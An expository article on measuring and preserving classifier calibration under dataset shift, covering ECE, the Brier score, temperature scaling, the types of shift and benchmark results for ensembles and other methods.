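# How well small task models and large pretrained models keep their calibration when the data shift

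## What calibration means and how it is measured

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as an X-ray to a diagnosis. Most classifiers compute a probability for every class and return the class with the highest probability. That probability is the model's confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct.

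A model's confidence matters because it affects decisions. A hospital can send images with low-confidence predictions to a physician, a use discussed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021). A self-driving car can rely more on its other sensors when the confidence of its camera network drops. Both arrangements fail when a wrong prediction has high confidence.

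Developers usually check calibration on data from the same source as the training data. Once a model is in use, its data often come from a different source, such as another hospital, another camera or a later year. Researchers call any such difference dataset shift. Calibration tends to get worse under shift, and researchers have studied whether large models pretrained on broad data lose less of it than small models trained for a single task. The answer depends partly on how a study measures calibration and on what it counts as a shift and as a large model.

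### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the reliability diagram

Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, its predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, because whether a single prediction is right or wrong doesn't show if 0.8 was the proper confidence.

A stricter definition covers every probability the model outputs, including those for the classes it did not pick. If a model gives the class "cat" a probability of 0.3 on some set of inputs, 30% of those inputs should be cats. Minderer and colleagues state both definitions but, like most studies on shift, work mostly with the weaker one, which covers only the predicted class.

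A model is overconfident if its mean confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident if it is below.

Calibration is usually plotted as a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows confidence from 0 to 1, divided into ten or fifteen intervals called bins. The height of the bar above each bin is the share of predictions in that bin that are correct. If the model is calibrated, the tops of the bars follow the diagonal. If it is overconfident, they fall below the diagonal, so the bar at 0.9 might reach only 0.7. Bars that rise above the diagonal indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a bar far from the diagonal may represent three predictions or three thousand.

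### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number and takes the size of the bins into account. For n predictions in M bins, where bin m holds n_m predictions with accuracy acc_m and mean confidence conf_m,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, each at one of two confidence levels, and another 1,000 on shifted data with the same confidences but lower accuracy.

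| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy, in-distribution | Gap | Accuracy, shifted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

On the in-distribution data, ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. On the shifted data, it is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23. ECE rises because accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.58 while mean confidence stays at 0.81.

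In this example, ECE equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy because the model is overconfident in both bins. The two measures differ when a model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in another. If the in-distribution accuracy of the lower group were 0.675 instead of 0.50, overall accuracy would be 0.81, the same as the mean confidence. ECE would still be 0.06, because it uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel.

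Some studies also report the maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin. Here it rises from 0.10 to 0.25.

### Brier score and negative log-likelihood

A model can have an ECE of zero and be useless. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease and a model predicts "healthy" with confidence 0.9 for everyone. It is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it never finds a sick patient. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes more generally that a model that always outputs the overall class frequencies is calibrated but uninformative. The paper therefore reports ECE alongside two measures on which such a model does not get the best score.

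The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the true class. Lower is better for both, and both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

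NLL and the Brier score differ in how they treat confident mistakes. If a model gives the true class a probability of 0.01, that prediction adds 4.6 to the summed NLL. If the probability is 0.0001, it adds 9.2, but the squared error on the true class only rises from 0.98 to just under 1. A few extreme errors can dominate NLL. The Brier score has the opposite weakness of responding little to the probabilities of rare events. Brier scores from different papers are also not always on the same scale, because Ovadia and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of classes and other authors do not.

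Neither measure isolates calibration. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *V-ECE* that any proper score splits into a calibration error and a remainder, which is the uncertainty that would be left if every confidence were corrected to match its accuracy. For the Brier score, the split is easy to compute by hand if we treat each prediction in the table as a forecast that the answer is right. A group with confidence c and accuracy a then contributes (c − a)² to the calibration error and a(1 − a) to the remainder.

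In-distribution, the Brier score is 0.1595, with 0.0055 from the calibration part and 0.154 from the remainder. On the shifted data, the score is 0.2755, with 0.0535 from the calibration part and 0.222 from the remainder. The score rises by 0.116, and more than half of the increase comes from the remainder. A worse Brier score under shift is therefore weak evidence of lost calibration unless the study also separates the two parts or reports ECE.

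### Why estimates of ECE can mislead

The formula above gives a biased estimate from a finite test set. Binning lowers the estimate because overconfident and underconfident predictions can land in the same bin and cancel. Small samples raise it because accuracy in a bin with few predictions differs from confidence by chance alone, and the absolute value counts every chance difference as an error.

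Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the effect by simulation. They generated data from an artificial model built to be perfectly calibrated, with confidences that resembled those of a real image classifier. With 200 predictions and 15 bins of equal width, the usual ECE formula repeatedly gave a substantial error over a million simulations. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to find the number of bins that minimizes it.

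A bias that was the same for every model would do little harm to comparisons. This one depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues derive it for the squared gap in a bin of n_i predictions:

$$\text{bias}_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\bigr)$$

Here A is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. For accuracy a, the variance of A is a(1 − a), which is largest when a is 0.5 and shrinks as a approaches 0 or 1. More accurate models also tend to have confidences that correlate more strongly with correctness, which raises the covariance and lowers the bias further.

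The ordinary, unsquared ECE behaves in a similar way. Suppose two perfectly calibrated models are each tested with 25 predictions per bin, and one has an accuracy of 0.9 in every bin and the other 0.5. Their true calibration error is zero, but on average the first will show an ECE of about 0.05 and the second about 0.08. With 2,500 predictions per bin, both averages fall to about a tenth of these values.

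The number of bins can reverse a conclusion about real models. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error for image networks from one family that differed in size and pretraining. The points lay close to a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether it sloped up or down, and so whether the more accurate networks appeared better or worse calibrated. They therefore looked at ECE and accuracy together and checked the ranking of models with other bin counts, the Brier score and NLL.

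Comparisons under shift are especially exposed to this problem because accuracy is usually lower on the shifted data and the shifted test set is often smaller. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 test images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but only 7,500 from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because a standard network misclassified them. With 100 equally filled bins, each bin holds 400 predictions for ImageNet and 75 for ImageNet-A. Chance gaps in bins of 75 are far too small to produce a jump like the one from 0.07 to 0.23 above, but they can easily change the order of two models whose ECEs differ by 0.01.

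Newer estimators try to avoid bins. The method of Berta and colleagues fits a correction to the model's probabilities on one part of the test data, then measures how much the correction helps on the rest. On average, its estimate is at or below the true calibration error, while a binned ECE tends to be too high on a small sample. Most published evidence on shift predates this method and uses bins.

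### Temperature scaling

Many studies report calibration twice, before and after a simple correction called temperature scaling. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number T, the temperature, before that step:

$$\text{softmax}(z/T)_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

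With two classes and scores (2, 0), the confidence is 0.88 at T = 1. At T = 2, the scores become (1, 0) and the confidence drops to 0.73. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence, to 0.98 at T = 0.5. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores with this property. They trace the idea to a test of calibration that the statistician D. R. Cox published in 1958.

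To choose T, a developer picks the value that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples the model was not trained on. A single number is hard to overfit, but Mattei and Loureiro note that if the model makes no mistakes on these held-out examples, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which would push every confidence to 1. This can happen by luck when the held-out set is small.

The correction often works very well on test data from the same source. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, it cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They assumed that the held-out and test data came from the same distribution, so we can't infer from this result whether a temperature fitted this way still suits shifted data.

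The correction also makes models easier to compare, because raw ECE can be misleading under shift. An underconfident model with confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.90 on familiar data has an ECE of 0.10. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 0.80 and leaves its confidence unchanged, its ECE falls to zero. The shift seems to have improved the model, but the drop in accuracy has only cancelled out the initial underconfidence. Fitting a temperature on in-distribution data first removes most of that underconfidence.

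### The 2017 finding on larger networks

Much of the later work tests the belief, which goes back to Guo and colleagues, that larger networks are worse calibrated. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour images in 100 classes. LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998, had a classification error of 44.9% and an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet, a more modern design, had a lower error of 27.8% but was far more overconfident, with an ECE of 16.5%.

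LeNet and ResNet differ in more than size, so the paper also varied size within the ResNet design. ECE grew substantially with the number of layers and, in 14-layer networks, with the width of each layer. Calibration was also worse in networks trained with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, or with weak weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Their explanation is that late in training, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence in them. A larger network has more capacity to do so. On CIFAR-100, they found that NLL on the test data rose while test error still fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse.

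They wrote that they could not claim causality. They trained the CIFAR-100 networks from scratch on that dataset, and all tests used data from the same source as the training data. The paper therefore provides no direct evidence about large pretrained models or shifted data. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues tested both and found that the trend with size was slight in recent image models and mostly reversed under shift.

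### Kinds of dataset shift

It helps to sort data shifts by whether they change the distribution of inputs, p(x), or the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x).

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the labels stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons.

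The images still show cats and dogs, but with different pixels. Corrupted inputs, such as blurred, pixelated or rotated images, are also examples of this kind of shift. Benchmarks often use them because a researcher can increase the corruption in steps and keep the correct labels.

In subpopulation shift, the data consist of groups whose proportions change between training and use. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as a mixture with new weights. In the extreme case, a subgroup is missing from the training data. For example, the class "dog" may cover some breeds in training and other breeds in use.

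In label shift, the class frequencies change while each class looks the same as before. Suppose a model is calibrated on training data in which half the patients are ill. At a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, only about 31% of the patients it gives a 0.80 probability of illness are ill. This follows from Bayes' rule and can happen even when no image looks unusual.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, for instance when a platform redefines which posts count as abusive. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any model, since training data cannot prepare a model for arbitrary changes in that relation. If the labels of a two-class task swap, predictions made with 0.9 confidence that used to be 90% accurate become 10% accurate.

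Real shifts usually mix these types. In the chest X-ray task from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the scanner, the patient population and the frequency of disease all change between the training data and the shifted data. The paper uses natural shifts like this one because findings on artificial corruptions do not always hold for them.

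When an input belongs to a class that the model has no label for, no available answer is correct, so there is no accuracy to compare with confidence. Ovadia and colleagues also test such inputs, but they check only whether the model's probabilities become more spread out.

### Three differences between small and large models

Small task models and large pretrained models differ in three ways at once: the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), whether they were pretrained, and how broad their training data were.

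A network without large-scale pretraining can have more parameters than a pretrained one. In the list by Minderer and colleagues, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that had no such pretraining, has 62.4 million parameters, while a pretrained network from the BiT family has 25.5 million. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of capacity. Of two Vision Transformer versions in the same list, the one with slightly fewer parameters needs more computation and is more powerful.

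Whether a model is pretrained is also separate from how broad its training data is. BiT networks with the same architecture have been pretrained on either 1.3 million images or about 300 million, and the range of images differs greatly between the two. Conversely, a developer can train a model from scratch on broad data for a single task.

How far a test set is shifted depends on the model's training data, so broad pretraining can make the shift smaller. Cartoons are shifted data for a model trained only on photographs. They are less of a shift for a model whose pretraining data included drawings and cartoons, even if its later task-specific training used only photographs. If the large model then keeps its calibration better, the cause may be its size, a general effect of pretraining, or its earlier exposure to similar images. A comparison that changes all three at once can show that one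 model is more reliable than the other on those data, but not which difference is responsible.

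## Why confidence and accuracy separate when the data change

Neural networks learn their probabilities by minimising a loss over the training examples. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the training labels, and some use squared error. Both are proper scoring rules, so they favour calibrated probabilities, but only when training reaches the minimum and the new data are distributed like the training data.

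### What the training loss guarantees

Minderer and colleagues note that the guarantee assumes unlimited data. In practice, a network may overfit its training examples, or its design may not be able to represent the true probabilities.

A model whose form doesn't suit the data can be poorly calibrated even with unlimited training data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Each input is a single number, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for class 0 and from −1 to 3 for class 1. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally likely, so the true probability of class 1 is 0.5. It is 0 below that range and 1 above it. Logistic regression fits a smooth S-shaped curve, which cannot follow these steps. Just below x = 1, the best-fitting curve gives about 0.8, although the true probability is 0.5. A model that always outputs 0.5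 would be calibrated, but its loss is higher than the curve's, so training moves away from it.

The paper also proves that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its outputs lowers the expected loss. If predictions at 0.80 are right 72% of the time, replacing 0.80 with 0.72 lowers the expected loss, so the model is not perfectly calibrated.

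A model tends to be well calibrated when no simple adjustment of its predicted probabilities would lower its expected loss by much. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that deep networks often come close to meeting this condition because a few extra layers could make such an adjustment, so training would already have found the gain. But the condition concerns the loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. With very large training sets the two losses are nearly equal, which is a reason to expect better calibration from models trained on more data. The expected loss is still an average over one distribution, though, and on another distribution a different adjustment may lower it.

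### Two groups with the same confidence

Suppose a model's inputs fall into two groups, A and B. The model gives every input a confidence of 0.8, and it is right 90% of the time on A and 70% on B. On an even mix of the two, its accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated.

If B grows to 90% of the data, accuracy becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72 while confidence stays at 0.80, so the model is overconfident by 8 points. If A grows to 90% instead, accuracy is 0.88 and the model is underconfident by 8 points. The individual inputs and their labels stay the same in both cases.

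A second model makes the same predictions but has a confidence of 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B. It stays calibrated under any mix of the two because its mean confidence changes with its accuracy. On the even mix, both models have the same accuracy and an ECE of zero, so a calibration test on in-distribution data gives the same result for both. But in a two-class task, the cross-entropy is 0.500 for the first model and 0.468 for the second, so training favours the second if the network can distinguish the groups.

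Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove a general version for covariate shift. Among inputs that receive the same score, the share with a given label is the same before and after the shift if and only if their average true probability of that label is the same. The first model violates this condition because it gives the score 0.8 to inputs with very different true probabilities. The condition holds in an example from the paper where the inputs move from a bell curve centred on −0.5 to one centred on 0.5. The scores and true probabilities are both symmetric around zero, so the calibration error does not change.

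ECE can also change when the true probability at each score stays the same. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) uses a model whose probability for class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), while the true probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Near x = 0 both are about 0.5, but at x = 0.5 the model gives 0.92 and the true probability is 0.62. As the inputs move away from zero, more of them fall where the model was already badly calibrated, and ECE rises. A low ECE on in-distribution data may therefore mean only that few test inputs fell in that region.

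### Calibration across groups

The second model meets a stricter requirement called multicalibration, which *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced as a protection against discrimination. It demands calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write it as

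$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}$$

Here f(X) is the predicted probability, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and each function h picks out or weights a group of inputs. Wu and colleagues recount a result by Kim and others about covariate shift. A model that meets this definition stays calibrated on the new data if the collection of functions h includes the density ratio, which is how much more common each input is in the new data than in the training data.

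In the example, when B grows from 50% to 90%, the density ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for A and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for B. The first model's errors, accuracy minus confidence, are +0.1 on A and −0.1 on B. Weighted by each group's original share and density ratio, they sum to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.1 = −0.08, which is the 8 points of overconfidence. The second model has no error in either group, so its weighted error is zero for any mix of A and B. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the result to collections that only approximate the density ratio well.

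Ordinary training can produce some of this calibration without a list of groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) bounds a model's average calibration gap across groups. For squared error, the gap is at most 4√(L − L*), where L is the model's loss and L* is the loss of the best predictor that uses both the input features and the group. In the example, L is 0.16 and L* is 0.15, so the bound is 0.4, well above the actual gap of 0.1.

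L stays above L* if the features do not show who belongs to a group that matters for the prediction, or if the model is too simple to use them. In experiments on census income data and on records of criminal defendants, Liu and colleagues found that trained models were fairly close to calibrated for many groups, including some whose membership was not given to the models.

Training does little to correct confidence errors on rare groups. If group B makes up only 1% of the training data, a confidence error of 0.1 on B adds just 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 to the squared loss. The error adds substantially to the loss only when B becomes common.

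*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) relates a network's size to its average error on groups within the data. The groups are those that a network with k nodes can identify, and the larger network has n nodes and the lowest squared loss possible at its size. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, the larger network's average error on any such group, multiplied by the group's share of the data, is at most √α. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, this product is at most 0.1 for all but at most 10,200 values of n.

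The proof works because adding k nodes could correct any larger error and would lower the loss by more than α. The squared loss lies between 0 and 1, so the best achievable loss can fall that much at only a limited number of sizes. The theorem is about what large networks can represent. It does not show that training finds the best network or that a limited training set is enough, and the paper warns against reading it as a guarantee that ordinary training produces fair models.

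### Calibration across domains

A developer often knows where the data came from but not which groups matter. Suppose a classifier gives some patients a 0.9 probability of illness, and 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at another. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) use this example in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* to argue that the classifier probably relies on something that differs between hospitals. If 90% of these patients are ill at both hospitals, the score means the same thing in both places. A model calibrated at each of several hospitals is also calibrated on any mix of their patients.

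Data from a new hospital may not resemble any such mix. For lung cancer, Wald and colleagues distinguish smoking, which causes the disease, from signs of the disease in an X-ray and from marks that technicians add to the image. The marks may correlate with cancer at one hospital but not at another, so a model that uses them can fail at the second hospital.

They prove that calibration can rule this out in a simplified setting where the features follow normal distributions and the classifier is linear. If there are d unstable features, a classifier that is calibrated on more than 2d sufficiently varied training domains gives those features zero weight, and is then also calibrated on every other domain of the same kind. With ten unstable features, this requires at least 21 training domains.

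The proof assumes that the domain does not affect the label directly, that no relevant variable is hidden, and that each domain has unlimited data. Wald and colleagues call these results a motivation for their training method, not a full justification. In their main experiments on real data, they report accuracy on new domains, which is weak evidence about calibration there.

### What richer features could add

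These results support an argument for large pretrained models. A small network trained from scratch learns the distinctions that lower its loss on one task. If the difference between A and B matters little for that task, the network may treat both groups alike, as the first model does. A pretrained network may already have features that separate the groups because they were useful in pretraining. It would then need the task data only to learn how reliable its predictions are in each group. However, none of the theorems compares a pretrained model with one trained from scratch, so whether this happens has to be tested by experiment.

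Features that separate groups of inputs do not determine the right confidence for each group. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time on group B, which is missing from the task data. Its accuracy on B can't be measured from that data, so it could recognise B as different and still have a confidence of 0.9 on it. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) found in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* that accuracy fell much more than confidence on subtypes absent from training.

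The argument fails completely when the relation between input and label changes. Suppose the second model's accuracy on B drops from 70% to 50% because the labels of some inputs have changed. With B at 90% of the data, the model's mean confidence is still 0.72, but its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Richer features cannot prevent this because the inputs have not changed.

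Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to such shifts by letting the functions h depend on the label as well as the input. If h is the label itself, meeting the extended requirement would mean predicting every label with certainty, which is impossible when labels are noisy. A guarantee is therefore possible only for a limited set of shifts chosen in advance.

### High confidence far from the training data

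A network's design affects its confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input pushes the confidence of such a network towards 1.

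A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If we multiply an input x by a growing factor α, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. The score of class k is then

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. Unless two classes tie for the largest product with x, the leading class pulls away from the others in proportion to α. Softmax turns this growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

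With two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.993 at α = 10. With temperature scaling, confidence still rises with α, but more slowly. A temperature of 2 halves the lead, so the confidence reaches 0.993 at α = 20.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded, so Hein and colleagues also tested networks on ordinary images from other datasets. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images. Its mean confidence was still 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, and 0.83 on smoothed random noise, compared with the 0.10 it would have if it gave every class equal probability.

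Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each class score is a sum of terms that shrink to zero with distance from the training examples. Far from all the examples, the scores become nearly equal, so with K classes the confidence approaches 1/K.

Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, mean confidence on images of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like the training images, it stayed at 0.76. Even after this training, scaling an input by a large enough factor still produced high confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network,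 whose probability dominates far from the training data.

The theorem holds for ReLU networks of any size, pretrained or not. Broad pretraining can only reduce the number of realistic inputs that are far from the training data. The proof does not cover Transformers, which most large language models use, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

### The gap identity

Define the gap as mean confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive gap is overconfidence. Whatever the cause of a shift, subtracting the gap before it from the gap after it gives

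$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + \text{accuracy lost} - \text{confidence lost}$$

This is plain arithmetic and explains nothing by itself, but it shows which quantities a study has to report. In percentage points:

| Case | Old gap | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on both groups, B grows to 90% | 0 | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B, same shift | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
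| Calibrated at the start | 0 | 10 | 3 | +7 |
| Underconfident at the start | −9 | 10 | 3 | −2 |

The shift affects the last two models in the same way, but the calibrated one becomes overconfident by 7 points, while the other goes from 9 points underconfident to 2. If every bin stays underconfident, the second model's ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.02, even though its confidence barely changed when its accuracy fell. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this pattern in several recent image models.

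A stronger shift can reverse this apparent improvement. If it lowers the same model's accuracy by another 10 points and its confidence by 3, confidence minus accuracy moves from −2 to +5 points and ECE starts to rise.

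## Benchmarks of models trained for one task

Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern in 2019 for measuring how far a model's confidence falls when its accuracy falls. They trained models on clean data and tested them on data that differed from it more and more. In August 2026, Su and colleagues measured calibration under another kind of shift, in which images look normal but show unfamiliar members of known categories. Almost all the models in both studies learned a single task from scratch.

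### Corrupted images, text and ad clicks

Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Their other main tasks were recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), sorting newsgroup posts by topic, and predicting whether a user clicks on an online ad, using 37 million examples.

The shifted photographs come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019). Their corruptions imitate noise, blur, bad weather and digital faults such as pixelation, and each type has five severities. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types, which gives 80 corrupted versions of each test set with the original labels. Some types are harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of ImageNet photographs with changed brightness and 88.6% of those with Gaussian noise.

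The digits were rotated or moved sideways. In the ad data, each categorical entry had a fixed chance of being replaced with a random new value, which roughly imitates categories appearing and disappearing over time. The text model was trained on ten newsgroup topics and then tested on posts about ten others. It had no correct label for those posts, so this experiment tests only whether the model becomes less certain.

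The comparison includes an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling fitted on clean held-out data, and several methods that average many predictions:

- An ensemble averages networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Ovadia and colleagues used ten.
- Dropout switches off random units in the network. They left it on at test time and averaged 128 predictions per photograph.
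- Stochastic variational inference (SVI) learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and averages predictions over weights drawn from these distributions.

They also tried dropout and SVI on the last layer alone.

### Calibration error under corruption

For every method, ECE rose as the corruption became more severe. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted test sets, in percentage points. ECE was above the upper quartile on a quarter of these test sets.

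| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The ImageNet network had a lower upper quartile than the CIFAR-10 network. It is larger and was trained on more images, but it also has 1,000 classes instead of ten, so this comparison can't show whether size or data caused the difference.

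These quartiles mix the severities. For a step-by-step picture, we can turn to *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* by Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), which reports ECE at each severity for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100:

| Severity | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 10.8 | 15.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 13.9 | 16.8 | 19.9 | 23.6 | 29.3 |

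This model's calibration error tripled between clean images and the highest severity, with or without temperature scaling. Temperature scaling did little to reduce it even on clean images.

In the 2019 results, temperature scaling helped much more at first, then lost part of its benefit as the data shifted. On ImageNet, it lowered the lower quartile of expected calibration error (ECE) by 46% but the upper quartile by only 21%. On CIFAR-10, the reductions were 61% and 38%. A temperature fitted on clean data corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on that data, but it does not make confidence fall as much as accuracy when the data shift.

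On the ad data, temperature scaling raised the ordinary network's median ECE over the shifted test sets from 9.7 points to 11.3. This would happen if the network was slightly underconfident on clean data, because the fitted temperature would then raise its confidence and add to the overconfidence caused by the shift.

### How much ensembles help

Ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong corruption. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of their ECE was 5.3 points, about a third of the ordinary network's. An ensemble averages its members' predictions, which lowers its confidence whenever they disagree. If half the members give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and the other half give the reverse, the ensemble's confidence is 0.5.

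An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one. Five networks gave most of the gain, although increasing the number to 50 still helped a little.

The ranking of methods differed between datasets. For ad clicks, the ensemble's median ECE of 10.0 points was no better than the ordinary network's, and dropout did best with 8.5. The ensemble still had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout did better once the chance of randomising an entry exceeded 60%. When Ovadia and colleagues split the Brier score into its parts, the calibration part appeared to explain most of this ranking, so ECE and the Brier score lead to different conclusions about the ensemble's calibration on these data. For handwritten digits, SVI had the lowest accuracy on clean images but the best Brier score under strong shift. Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get SVI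 to work on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

Only the ensemble's predictions were consistently less certain on newsgroup posts about unfamiliar topics than on posts about familiar ones. Another test mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown classes. Even with the ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. This figure depends on how many of the sequences come from unknown classes, because every prediction for those sequences counts as wrong.

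*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) later compared methods on shifts from real applications. Ensembles of convolutional image networks were again more accurate and better calibrated than Bayesian methods that describe the uncertainty around a single solution. Their lead was wide even when all members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of their last layers.

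### Ensembles and larger single networks

An ensemble has more parameters than one of its members, so its better calibration could come from its size. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or strong corruption.

This is a limited test of size. Doubling the filters gives such a network about four times as many parameters, while the ensemble had ten times as many as a single member. The wider networks were also trained on the same images as the narrow ones, so the result doesn't show how much a larger network could gain from more data.

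*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) made a broader comparison between ensembles and single networks, using 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. For single networks, ECE on shifted data was hard to predict from ECE on in-distribution data. A version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy was more predictable. By that measure, ensembles were no better calibrated on shifted data than single networks with similar in-distribution calibration.

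In one comparison, a single wider network matched an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. The ensemble and the wider network also improved over a single ResNet on largely the same inputs.

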